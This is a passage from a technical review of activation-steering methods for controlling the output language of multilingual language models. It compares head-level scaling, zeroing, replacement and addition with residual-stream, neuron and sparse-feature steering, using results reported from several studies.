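The language heads supply a signal for the language, and the feed-forward blocks of the last three layers use it to turn the concept into a French or German word. When the researchers copied in the language heads' outputs but held those feed-forward blocks at their normal values, the language changed in only 0.9% of cases. Holding the other attention heads in those layers instead made little difference, and the language still changed in 91.3% of cases.

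If that is right, the late blocks should also translate a concept that didn't come from the image. The researchers tested this by adding the vector for an unrelated English noun to the residual stream at layer 26 of 36 while the model was answering in German, French or Chinese. The model wrote the noun in the language of the question in 74.6% of cases and in English in 4.6%. When they added the same vector after the language heads, the model wrote the English word in 69.2% of cases and the translation in 3.8%. This is encouraging for steering, because a small change to the language signal can rely on vocabulary the model already has, though it also means steering can't supply vocabulary the model lacks.

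Some information about the language bypasses the 16 heads, so Chinese answers stayed Chinese with those heads off. When the researchers also zeroed 64 other heads, 90% of the answers switched to English, but zeroing only the 64 had no effect. Replacing the residual stream at layer 8 with its average from English prompts worked almost as well as zeroing the 64 heads, and it also worked only with the 16 heads off. Information about Chinese therefore reaches the output by two routes, and either one is enough. French has a weaker second route, and the researchers found none for German.

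A harder version of the task used sixteen drawn objects instead of four shapes. The language heads still changed the language in 87.6% of cases and almost never carried over the other image's object. But the gaze heads carried the object over in only 9.8% of cases, and a partly different set of heads was responsible for most of the transfer. Which heads carry content depends on the task, so an operator can't use one fixed list of content heads to avoid.

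### Separation may depend on size

The researchers repeated the shape task on two smaller models from the same family and searched for the heads again in each. The first two rows of the table show the results of copying 16 language heads from a run in another language.

| | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language changed, own shape kept | 23.7% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| Other run's word copied | 55.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
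| Gaze-head similarity, same image in two languages | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Gaze-head similarity, two images in one language | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The 2B model can do the task without patching, answering correctly in the right language 97.5% of the time. The gaze heads' outputs also separate content from language more clearly in the larger models, with the gap between the last two rows growing from 0.09 in the smallest model to 0.45 in the largest.

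The number of heads could explain part of this. The 2B model has 448 attention heads, against 1,152 in each of the other two, so 16 heads are 3.6% of the total in the smallest model and 1.4% in the others. When a model has fewer heads, each may serve more functions. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers didn't run the language tasks on the 32B version. Still, the noisy vectors in Gemma 3 270M are consistent with such a rule, and operators have reason to be more careful with models of 2 billion parameters or fewer.

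### Heads that link source words to their translations

The experiments so far tested answers of one word or one sentence. Longer answers depend on heads that keep fetching information from the prompt and what the model has already written. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that do this across languages, which they call retrieval-transition heads.

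They hid an English sentence in a long English text and asked about it in another language. One of the hidden sentences recommends a walk in a Beijing park. If a head attends most strongly to the English "walk" while the model is writing the German "Spaziergang", that step counts towards the head's score:

$$\text{RTS}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_i a_{h,i}^{t} \in f^{-1}(o_t)\right]$$

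Here $a_{h,i}^{t}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to input token $i$ at step $t$, $o_t$ is the token being written, and $f^{-1}(o_t)$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence that correspond to it. $N$ is the number of tokens evaluated and $M$ is the limit of 50 output tokens. A second language model matched the words, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.89 against human annotation, so the scores are somewhat noisy.

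These heads are mostly different from ordinary retrieval heads, which copy a word from the prompt unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-15 lists for the two types shared only 2 heads for English, German and Swahili, though the overlap grew to about half in the top 50.

Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads at a time and tested the models on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Each question and its answer were in the same language, so the task needed no translation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

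| Heads masked | English | Chinese | German | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 48.0 | 60.7 |
| 25 random heads | 69.2 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 27.2 | 52.0 |
| 25 retrieval heads | 56.0 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 38.9 |
| 25 retrieval-transition heads | 3.6 | 5.6 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

Masking about 2% of the model's heads lowered accuracy by 54 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B lost 17 points, from a much lower starting score of 24.7%. Even masking random heads lowered Llama's accuracy by 8.7 points, mostly in Swahili, so not all of the loss comes from what the chosen heads do.

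The collapse in English is the most informative result, because answering an English problem in English doesn't require the model to cross between languages. If these heads only linked languages, the model shouldn't have needed them here. They seem to do something more general that reasoning depends on. The errors Qwen2.5-7B made on German multiple-choice questions also suggest this. With retrieval-transition heads masked, 64% of the failures examined were incoherent or repetitive, against 13% with retrieval heads masked. A language model classified the failures, and it agreed with a human on 78% of a sample of 50.

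This damage may not show up in short answers. On MLQA, where the model only has to find a phrase in a passage, masking the retrieval-transition heads lowered Llama's German score from 36.8 to 34.4, a smaller drop than masking ordinary retrieval heads caused. The same model lost 44 points on German maths. The shape task needs only a one-word answer, so the clean separation there is weak evidence that steering would leave a long calculation intact.

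None of this shows that language heads are retrieval-transition heads. Patel and colleagues didn't test whether masking changed the output language, and neither they nor Lasnier's group compared the two lists of heads. One indirect comparison suggests the lists differ. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed LAHIS, identified heads in a small Qwen3 model that attend to the source word being translated. Lasnier and colleagues found none of these among their heads, which could be because the averaging in Lasnier's search removes whatever is tied to a particular word. If so, the averaging helps an operator, because it favours heads whose useful output is the same in every sentence.

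### Word order

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests whether a model's signal for word order is separate from its signal for language. In one example, Llama 3 8B is translating "the green car" into French, where the noun comes first, so the next word should be "voiture". The researchers copy in the internal state from a run translating "the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first. The next word the model produces then shows what the copied state contained.

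| Layer copied | Next word | What came from the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | voiture (French, "car") | nothing |
| From 14 | verte (French, "green") | word order |
| From 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| From 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and content |

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of sentence, word order came first, then language, then content. The effect of word order alone was small. For noun phrases in Llama 3, copying layer 14 added only 0.09 to the average probability of the word with the new order but the old language and content.

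Most of this effect came from a single head in the relevant layer, which was head 25 in layer 14 for Llama 3 and head 0 in layer 15 for Aya Expanse. Replacing that head's output with an average from a language with a different word order shifted the prediction towards that order, but had little effect on the language of the prediction. In mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the strongest word-order head also affected the language. This again fits the idea that small models separate language and word order less, although mGPT also differs in having balanced training data.

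This order differs from Qian and Scherrer's finding that the choice of a specific non-English language came after content. The prompts may explain the difference, because those in the word-order experiments already contained the start of the translation, such as "J'ai vu la", which shows early on which language to use.

Changing the language in a later layer risks leaving the earlier choice of word order in place. In Turkish, "the woman closes the window" becomes "woman window closes". A model steered into Turkish after it has chosen English word order might put the verb where the object belongs. Steering at every token may limit this, because the Turkish words already written also make Turkish grammar more likely. *Separating Syntax from Language* doesn't test steering, so this is a guess, but measuring language accuracy alone would not reveal such errors.

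### Reasoning routes that differ by language

Language and content could also be entangled if the model used different heads to reason in different languages. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, tested this with questions that need two facts, such as the capital of tennis player Rod Laver's country. The model must first work out "Australia", the bridge, and then use it to reach "Canberra". They studied Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using only questions for which the model knew each fact separately.

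To find heads that carry the bridge, they computed LAHIS scores on three kinds of question and combined them:

$$\text{BRS}(h) = z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{two}}) - z(I_{\text{second}})$$

$I_{\text{first}}$ is the head's importance when the question asks for the bridge, $I_{\text{two}}$ when it asks for the final answer without naming the bridge, and $I_{\text{second}}$ when the question names the bridge. The function $z$ puts the three on a common scale. A head scores highly if it matters when the model has to work out the bridge but not when the question names it. A further filter kept only heads whose removal made the right answer less likely. Another, applied to heads specific to one language, kept only those in layers where the bridge could be read out.

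Kim and colleagues found one group of heads that mattered in all five languages, made up of 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's. They also found a separate group for each language, with 8 to 31 heads in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen. These groups barely overlapped, with an average Jaccard index of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. The procedure exaggerates the separation somewhat, since it removes the shared heads before looking for language-specific ones, and its last filter cut Llama's Korean group from 114 heads to 8.

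Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of roughly 2 to 8. It raised the loss on that answer by 39 to 89 times as much as doing the same to random heads, but these multiples are large because replacing random heads had almost no effect. The language-specific groups had smaller effects, cutting the probability by a factor of 1.1 to 2.5.

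Kim and colleagues doubled the shared heads' outputs on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. Llama then answered 45% of them correctly on average, and 51.7% in Japanese, compared with 10% when they doubled random heads. Qwen answered 25% correctly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad English multiple-choice test, changed by at most 2.1 points. So reasoning heads can tolerate some strengthening, though Kim and colleagues note that greater strengthening does more harm on questions the model already answered correctly.

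The language-specific groups matter more for steering. A head could rank highly for Korean because it passes along facts when the model processes a Korean question. Weakening that head to stop the model from writing Korean might also make the model worse at answering Korean questions.

### Which heads are safer to change

The safest heads to steer are language heads found by activation patching on prompts that keep the content fixed, in a model of at least about 4 billion parameters. In both translation and the shape task, intervening on these heads could change the language and leave the content mostly intact. Setting them to their usual output for the target language is also milder than removing them, which damaged even translations into English.

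Heads chosen by LAHIS are riskier. A head can score highly because it determines the answer's language, helps the model process text in that language, or carries facts through a question. Kim and colleagues used the same scores as the first step in finding reasoning heads. Their questions were very different from the Wikipedia text on which Liu and colleagues computed the scores, so the two lists of heads may differ, but the method doesn't prevent them from overlapping.

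An operator should not change translation heads or retrieval-transition heads, and should avoid weakening bridge routing heads. Changing the word-order heads is less risky but also less useful, since it barely affects the language of the answer.

The lists can overlap, so it would make sense to drop any language head that also ranks highly in one of the other searches. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, an operator could steer with all the language heads, then without those that are also among the top 25 retrieval-transition heads, and compare maths accuracy. Nobody appears to have run this comparison, which would show whether the separation seen in short answers holds over several steps of reasoning.

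## Four ways to change a head's output, and how well each changes the language

An operator with a list of language heads can change their outputs in four simple ways: multiply them by a number, set them to zero, replace them with a fixed average, or add a steering vector. None of these changes the model's weights, so the operator can use them for one request and not the next. The methods differ mainly in how much of the head's own response to the prompt they preserve. Replacement has worked best so far for forcing a particular language, though the evidence for it comes from very short answers.

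### The formulas, and where each one acts

Let $a_h$ be the output of head $h$ at one token, before the layer's output matrix $W_O$. Let $\bar{a}_h^{L}$ be the average of that output over example prompts that call for an answer in language $L$. Each method puts something else in place of $a_h$:

| Method | New output | What the operator has to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | $g\,a_h$ | a number $g$ for each head |
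| Zeroing | $0$ | nothing beyond the list of heads |
| Replacement | $\bar{a}_h^{L}$ | average outputs for language $L$ |
| Addition | $a_h + \alpha\,\bar{a}_h^{L}$ | the same averages, and a steering strength $\alpha$ |

All four methods replace the head's output with $g\,a_h + \beta\,\bar{a}_h^{L}$, where $g$ scales the head's own output $a_h$ and $\beta$ scales the average $\bar{a}_h^{L}$. Zeroing sets both $g$ and $\beta$ to 0, replacement sets $g = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and addition sets $g = 1$ and $\beta = \alpha$.

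Scaling needs little preparation. Liu and colleagues apply the number $g$, which they call a gate, just before $W_O$. The gate is the same for every token, including those in the prompt, so a head with a gate of zero contributes nothing both while the model reads an article and while it writes the summary. An operator can choose the gates by hand or learn them from examples, as Liu and colleagues did to raise question-answering accuracy.

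Replacement first requires some example runs. For each language, the researchers in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* gave the model a set of images with questions in that language, recorded each language head's output at the last token of the prompt, and averaged these outputs. Then, on a new image, they overwrote the heads' outputs with the averages for the language they wanted, which contain nothing from the new image. They did this at the last prompt token and at every token the model generated.

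For addition, Lasnier and colleagues add the head's average contribution, scaled by $\alpha$, to the residual stream at every token the model generates. They add it after the output matrix, but the matrix is linear, so adding the average before it has the same effect:

$$(a_h + \alpha\,\bar{a}_h^{L})\,W_O^{(h)} = a_h W_O^{(h)} + \alpha\,\bar{a}_h^{L} W_O^{(h)}$$

This holds exactly in models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, but Gemma 3 rescales a layer's combined attention output before adding it to the stream. A vector added directly to the stream skips this rescaling, so in Gemma an $\alpha$ of 1 may not have as strong an effect as the head does.

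### An illustrative example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a head's output has one direction that matters for language, with positive values favouring French and negative values favouring English. The head averages +3 in French contexts. On an English prompt it gives −1, and on a prompt that mixes the two languages it gives +1. An operator who wants French could try any of the following:

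| Change to the head | English prompt | Mixed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +1 |
| Double it ($g = 2$) | −2 | +2 |
| Set it to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Add the French average ($\alpha = 1$) | +2 | +4 |
| Replace it with the French average | +3 | +3 |

Doubling the head's output on the English prompt pushes the model further towards English, when the operator wants French. Scaling up a head strengthens the effect it already has on a given input, so it helps only when the head already pushes towards the wanted language. Zeroing the head helps on the English prompt but hurts on the mixed one, where it removes a push towards French.

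Addition shifts the head's output by the same amount for both prompts, so the two outputs still differ. Replacement gives both prompts the same output, which makes the result predictable but also removes any other information about the prompt that the output contained. A real head in Qwen3-VL-8B outputs 128 numbers per token, and replacement fixes all of them, including any unrelated to language.

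With addition, the operator also has to choose $\alpha$. The result on the English prompt is $-1 + 3\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 1/3 only cancels the English signal, 4/3 gives the same +3 as replacement, and 3 gives +8, far above what the head normally produces even in French.

Zero has no special meaning on this scale. A head could average +5 in English contexts and +9 in French ones and never output zero in either. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over some reference texts and the deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zeroing removes both parts, while replacing the output with the average removes only the deviation. The usual reason for preferring averages, given in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), is that they are less likely to produce activations that never occur in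 normal use. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zeroing and averaging as different doses of one intervention, some of which fall outside the head's normal range.

In that work, the averages come from general text to remove the head's information about a particular prompt. An operator who wants French needs an average over French contexts, which replaces that information with a French signal.

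### Zeroing English heads to stop English summaries

Liu and colleagues tested zeroing on the failure described at the start, in which Mistral-7B summarises foreign-language news articles in English. They used LAHIS to rank the model's heads by importance for English, then zeroed the top 5% (about 51 of 1,024) for Spanish and Vietnamese articles and the top 1% (about 10) for Hindi, Japanese and Thai. Each language had 100 articles, and the instruction was in the same language as the article. They used FastText to identify the language of each summary and BERTScore to compare the summary with a reference in the article's language.

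| Language | English heads off | Right language, before | Right language, after | BERTScore, before | BERTScore, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 5% | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Spanish | 5% | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Hindi | 1% | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Thai | 1% | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |
| Japanese | 1% | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |

All 100 attempts succeeded, so the measured effect on language is as large as it could be. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that uncertainty is small compared with the improvement for Vietnamese, which started at 35%.

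The rise in BERTScore is much weaker evidence that the summaries stayed good. English summaries score low here just for being in English, so the change of language alone raises the score. By a rough calculation, this could account for the whole rise in Vietnamese, from 50.2 to 80.3, if the 35% of summaries already in Vietnamese averaged 80.3 and the English ones averaged 34. The English summaries would need to have averaged 28 for Spanish, 26 for Hindi and 23 for Thai. Liu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the English summaries, so how much of the rise came from the change of language alone is unknown.

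Japanese gives a clearer test of whether switching off heads harms the summaries, because the model already wrote 99 of the 100 in Japanese and a change of language could barely affect the score. Switching off about 10 English heads moved the score from 81.48 to 81.54, so it did no measurable harm to Japanese summaries. There is no equally clear test for switching off 5% of heads, because both languages tested at that level had many English summaries to begin with.

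The one example that Liu and colleagues print is less reassuring. The unchanged model summarized a Thai article in English, saying that African twin girls joined at the head had been separated after 18 hours of surgery. With English heads turned off, the model wrote its summary in Thai. It began with the separation and the surgery but left out that the girls were twins and where they came from, and it stopped partway through the second girl's name. One example isn't enough to tell whether such problems were common.

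This intervention only weakens the model's push towards English. The model then answers in Vietnamese or Thai because the article and the instruction in the prompt already indicate that language. The same list of English heads therefore works for every other language, but the method could not make the model answer an English question in Thai, because the prompt would contain no signal to use Thai.

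Of the five languages, only Spanish and Vietnamese use the Latin alphabet, as English does. Perhaps it is harder to keep a model from answering in English when its answer could begin with the same letters, but five languages are too few to tell. Liu and colleagues compared the results with the unchanged model, not with a model missing the same number of random heads. Removing random heads barely affected perplexity in their other tests, so it would be surprising if doing so corrected the language here.

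Zeroing works badly when it removes heads that the model needs for every language except English. When Lasnier and colleagues zeroed the language heads found by patching in Gemma 3 12B, the model mixed several languages in one sentence. Those heads help the model switch away from English, whereas Liu and colleagues removed heads that ranked highly for English, so the two results are compatible.

There is less evidence on strengthening heads. Liu and colleagues tried gates above one to change which of two conflicting facts the model used, but they didn't measure the language of the answer. The illustrative example suggests that a stronger gate would be unreliable for switching languages, since it works only if the head's output already favours the target language.

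### Adding average outputs to steer translation

Lasnier and colleagues tested addition on prompts that contained a sentence to translate but no instruction or target language, so the added vectors had to supply both the task and the language. The test used 1,012 sentences per language that were not used to find the heads or build the vectors.

In Gemma 3 12B, adding vectors at the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of translation heads worked as well as or slightly better than an explicit instruction to translate from one named language into another. Translations out of English averaged 34.9 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. They averaged 4.7 on MetricX, a learned measure of errors that runs from 0 to 25, with lower scores being better.

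Ordinary prompting with five example translations scored 37.5 on BLEU and 4.1 on MetricX. The steered model did slightly worse, even though its vectors come from the examples. The size of the gap is uncertain because Lasnier and colleagues describe the prompting scores as averages over all translation directions, including the easier ones into English.

Adding vectors at only the language heads or only the translation heads gave low scores. The outputs from steering only the language heads may still have been in the right language, since an answer such as "Vrai" is in French but counts as a failed translation. Lasnier and colleagues showed that adding both kinds of vector together is enough to produce a translation, but they scored the outputs for translation quality and didn't separately measure how many were in the target language.

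In a chat assistant, the user's request sets the task, so the translation vectors should be unnecessary. They might even make the model translate a question that the user wanted answered. An operator would more likely add only the language vectors, but this experiment provides little evidence of how well that works when the prompt contains a full request.

Smaller models gave broadly similar results. In Gemma 3 1B and 4B, steering was competitive with the instruction, especially for translation into English. In Gemma 3 270M, steering was much better, mainly because a model that small follows instructions poorly. The number of example translations used to build the vectors mattered about as much as it does in prompting. More examples generally gave better vectors, but quality fell slightly when there were many, perhaps because a fixed number of vectors can hold only a limited amount of information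 from the examples.

Better control of the output language doesn't always improve translation. Lasnier and colleagues report that translation vectors built earlier by Wang, Li and colleagues reduced wrong-language output but did not improve translation quality.

### How strong to make the added vector

Most of these experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which adds each head's usual contribution once. Lasnier and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, translating from English into French and Swahili. The best values lay between about 0.5 and 3. Steering fewer heads required a larger $\alpha$, but too large a value broke the model's output.

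Steering fewer heads takes a larger $\alpha$, probably because later layers respond to the sum of the heads' vectors. If ten heads each supply 1 unit towards French when $\alpha$ is 1, and the model needs 10 units to switch, an $\alpha$ of 1 is enough. With only five of those heads, it takes an $\alpha$ of 2. Real heads don't contribute equally or all push in the same direction, so the relationship is only approximate.

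An operator can therefore steer many heads weakly or a few heads strongly. Steering more heads allows a smaller $\alpha$, which keeps each head's contribution closer to its normal range, but the lower-ranked heads affect language less and are more likely to do something else as well. Steering only the few best heads avoids that but requires a larger $\alpha$. The translation results don't clearly favour either approach, so an operator would have to try several combinations of head count and $\alpha$ on their model.

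Negative values of $\alpha$ were extremely disruptive. Subtracting the French vector removes more than what is specific to French, because the vector is an average of everything the head produces in French contexts, including what it also produces in every other language. Lasnier and colleagues also applied the same negative value to the translation heads, which would work against preserving the meaning of the sentence.

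*How VLMs Plan What's Next* supports this explanation, since subtraction worked well there with a different kind of vector. The researchers summed the average outputs of the 16 language heads under French, subtracted the same sum under English, and added the difference to the residual stream at layer 24. Taking the difference mostly cancels out what the heads produce in both languages. Subtracting this vector from French runs turned every answer into English, as did subtracting the German vector from German runs. An operator who wants to push a model away from a language should therefore use a difference of averages.

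In the other direction, the results depended heavily on the language and the task. The vectors came from language heads, but the researchers added each one at a single layer, as in the whole-layer steering methods. The table gives the percentage of English runs that switched.

| Test | To French | To Chinese | To German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming coloured shapes | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Naming drawn objects | 15 | 100 | 36 |
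| Text-only prompts, shape vectors | 65 | 100 | 60 |
| Text-only prompts, object vectors | 0 | 100 | 7 |

The nouns in the text-only prompts never appeared in the images, so the shape vectors carry something more general than the French words for a few shapes. But the object vectors always switched text-only prompts to Chinese and never to French. The researchers had fixed the layer and scale of the vectors in an earlier study with comic-strip images, so a larger scale might have given better results for French and German.

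### Zeroing against replacement on the same heads

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* also has the most direct comparison of two of the methods. The researchers took the same 16 language heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and either set their outputs to zero or replaced them with the English averages. The questions were in German, French or Chinese, and the images showed coloured shapes. The table shows how often the model answered in English.

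| Language of the question | Heads set to zero | Heads set to their English average |
|---|---|---|
| German | 99.6% | 100% |
| French | 88.4% | 100% |
| Chinese | 0% | 100% |

Zeroing random heads never produced an English answer, and replacing their outputs with averages from another language never switched the answer to that language. So the answer's language depends on which heads the researchers changed as well as what they replaced the outputs with.

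When 32 or 64 heads from the same ranking were zeroed, the model answered every French question in English but still answered every Chinese question in Chinese. With more than 64 zeroed, the output broke down.

Zeroing was even less reliable when the model had to name drawn objects. Across the three languages, the model answered in English in 23.7% of runs, compared with 62.7% for shapes. With replacement, it answered in English in every run on both tasks.

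Replacement also worked on photographs, so the heads and averages were not specific to rows of coloured shapes. The researchers asked in German which animals, vehicles or other objects were in a picture. They looked only at runs in which the model's first word was recognisably German, because names such as "Giraffe" and "Bus" are spelled the same in both languages. Setting the 16 heads to their English averages turned 96.5% of these runs into English, while doing the same to 16 random heads left 97% in German. This test again measured only the beginning of a short list.

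Zeroing had different effects in the smaller models of the same family. In the 4B model, it sent 54% of German and French runs to English and left every Chinese run in Chinese. In the 2B model, it sent 76% of German and French runs to English, and only 7% of Chinese runs stayed in Chinese. The 2B model may have no second source for Chinese, or zeroing 16 heads may do more damage there because they are a larger share of its total. An operator can't assume that because one model keeps answering in a language after zeroing, another will too.

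### Why Chinese survives zeroing but not replacement

Zeroing the 16 heads fails on Chinese because the second route bypasses them. Another invented example shows why replacing their output with their English average still works. Suppose the model writes Chinese when a total is above zero and English when it is below. The heads supply +3 and the second route supplies +2. Zeroing the heads leaves +2, so the answer is still in Chinese. If the heads' English average is −3, replacement gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the answer is in English.

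Zeroing only removes a head's language signal, so a second route can be enough to keep the model answering in the original language. Replacement adds a signal for the other language, which can outweigh the second route even if the operator hasn't found it. German has no detectable second route. In the example, the rest of the model might therefore contribute −1 because of its general tendency towards English, and zeroing would be enough to change the answer's language.

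The backup route is spread over many heads. Zeroing 16 of them along with the original 16 switched no Chinese answers. Zeroing 64 switched most, while zeroing 64 random heads switched none. The route also starts early. With the original 16 heads at zero, setting the residual stream at the last prompt token to its English average switched 31% of Chinese runs at layer 4 and all of them at layer 16. The original 16 heads are in layers 19 to 35, so the stream already marks the question as Chinese long before any of them act.

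Removing a head also understates how much it can do in some tasks unrelated to language choice. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes how later parts of a model can make up for a missing head. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. The Chinese case differs because the second signal is in the stream from the start, so later parts don't need to make up for the missing head.

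Backup heads are also hard to find by removing heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, on a task with three main heads and eight known backups. When the researchers removed single heads from the intact model and ranked them by the damage, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. When they ranked heads by how much more they mattered once the main heads were gone, the backup ranked higher 94% of the time. An operator who still wants to zero heads would need a search like the second one for each language, and would end up removing many more heads.

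Heads can influence the language of the answer even when zeroing them has no effect. Zeroing the 16 heads left the Chinese answers unchanged, but setting the same heads to an average can make the model stop answering in Chinese every time. After a failed zeroing test, an operator should therefore try replacement before dropping the heads from the list.

### Replacement with languages other than English

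When the researchers set the 16 heads to the average for a language other than that of the question, the model gave the right answer in the new language in 77.3% of runs for shapes and 85.2% for objects. English was the easiest target, while switching from English to another language was the hardest and needed 32 heads instead of 16. In a version of the task with shapes scattered over a blank canvas, setting 16 heads switched the language in 77.8% of runs, and setting 32 switched it in all of them.

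Operators are likely to want the hardest direction, for example when a company writes its instructions in English and its users read Thai. The model's tendency towards English probably works against the replacement here, just as the backup route for Chinese works against zeroing. Changing more heads overcomes this tendency but also replaces more of what the model would otherwise have computed from the prompt. The answers in these tests were still correct as well as in the right language, since a run counted as a success only if the model named the right shape or object.

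### Changing only the first token

An operator could also change the heads' outputs only at the start of the answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tested this by copying the outputs from a run in another language rather than using averages. Copying only at the first token changed the language in 90.7% of runs for shapes and 78.4% for objects, compared with 95.3% and 87.6% for copying at every token.

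Most of the effect therefore comes from the first token, after which the words already written help keep the model in the new language. The loss was larger for objects, whose names more often take several tokens, so the model had more chances to switch out of the new language mid-answer.

Changing only the first token poses less risk to the content, because every later token comes from the unmodified model. But these answers were at most eight tokens long. In a long answer, changing the first token does nothing directly to prevent a switch into English at a later sentence, as happened when the agents tested by Kuang and colleagues wrote an English line before using a tool.

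## Steering whole layers, neurons and sparse features instead of heads

Most work on steering a model's output language doesn't target particular heads. The usual method adds one vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, regardless of which heads or feed-forward blocks put the language signal there. Other methods change single neurons, or use a second network to split the stream into parts that are easier to interpret. Selecting heads requires an extra search, so it is only worthwhile if it controls the language better or harms the answer less.

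### Difference-of-means vectors

To build a difference-of-means vector, an operator runs the model on text in two languages, averages the stream at one layer for each language, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\Delta^l = \bar{x}^{\,l}_{\text{target}} - \bar{x}^{\,l}_{\text{source}}, \qquad x^l \leftarrow x^l + \alpha\,\frac{\Delta^l}{\|\Delta^l\|}$$

The vector is divided by its length, so α alone sets the size of the shift. An α of 5 here therefore isn't comparable with an α of 5 applied to a head's average output.

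Ordinary text is enough to build the steering vector. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language steering, builds its vectors from 10 million tokens of web text per language. Michaelov and colleagues used only 997 translated sentences per language and recorded the residual stream at the last word of each.

The hard part is choosing the layer and the strength together. In Llama 3.1 8B, *CLaS-Bench* found that a strength (α) of 1 was enough in early layers, while an α of 5 worked best around layer 20 of 32. Strong steering made the text incoherent in early layers but not in late ones, probably because the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, so the same α makes a relatively larger change early on. The best settings also differ between models. In Aya Expanse 8B, they were layer 4 and an α of 10.

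### Neurons, principal components and sparse features

A neuron, in this context, is one of the numbers that a feed-forward block computes internally. A method called LAPE (language activation probability entropy) looks for neurons that are active mainly in one language. It measures how often neuron $i$ is active on text in each language $k$, rescales these rates so that they add up to one, and computes their entropy:

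$$H_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k} \log p_{i,k}$$

A neuron's entropy is zero if it is active only on Thai, and log 32, or about 3.5, if it is equally active in 32 languages. To get Thai output, the operator raises the low-entropy Thai neurons towards their usual level on Thai text and can also zero the neurons of other languages. In the *CLaS-Bench* tests, which again used 10 million tokens per language, doing both worked better than raising the target language's neurons alone. In Llama 3.1, most of the selected neurons were in layers 24 to 28.

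Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so the result depends on which vectors go in. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev, 2025) applies PCA to the same sentences in two languages. Because the meanings match, language is the largest remaining difference, and the first component is roughly a language axis. Setting up the steering took only 200 parallel samples. The *CLaS-Bench* version instead runs PCA on each language separately and takes the 20 main components. Within Thai text, the largest differences between tokens probably have little to do with the language itself, which may be why this version did so badly.

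A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector in the stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The directions $d_j$ are called features, and for each token nearly all of the values $z_j$ are zero. For Gemma 2 9B, whose stream has 3,584 numbers per token, one public dictionary has 16,384 features at each layer. Some features are active mainly on text in a particular language, so raising the value $z_j$ of one of these should push the model towards that language.

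In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) steered the output language with a single sparse feature at a single layer. They used 1,000 translated sentence pairs per language to find the features whose activations differed most between that language and English, tested the top three at each layer, and reported the best. Gemma 2 9B then continued 500 English prompts in Chinese 97.8% of the time, in Japanese 93.8%, in Spanish 88.8% and in French 85.2%. Prompting gave lower figures, but they had to test it on an instruction-tuned version of the model, so the results aren't directly comparable.

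They also measured how similar the steered text was in meaning to the English prompt. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.51, close to the 0.46 for two unsteered English outputs from the same prompt. This is an easy standard to meet, because the prompts were open-ended and many different continuations would fit. One steered output continues "Artificial intelligence is important because" by saying in Spanish that it is the intelligence human beings have. The Spanish is fluent and on topic, but the statement is wrong.

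### Comparing the methods on one benchmark

*CLaS-Bench* tests most of these methods on the same 70 open-ended questions, such as "Can you explain the basics of quantum computing?", in 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. For each target language, the model answers all 32 versions of each question, which gives 2,240 answers.

The first score, $F$, is language accuracy, with FastText identifying the language of each answer. The second, $R$, is relevance. Another model, Qwen3 8B, rates each answer from 0 to 2 for relevance and coherence, with instructions to ignore its language. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

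$$S = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to respond in English, for example, $F$ was 3.7 and $R$ was 92.6. Their ordinary average is about 48, but their harmonic mean, $S$, is 7.1.

The table gives averages over the 32 languages. Two of its methods also add a vector to the stream. "Classifier direction" takes the vector from a linear classifier trained to tell the target language from others. Linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method, finds a direction that separates groups.

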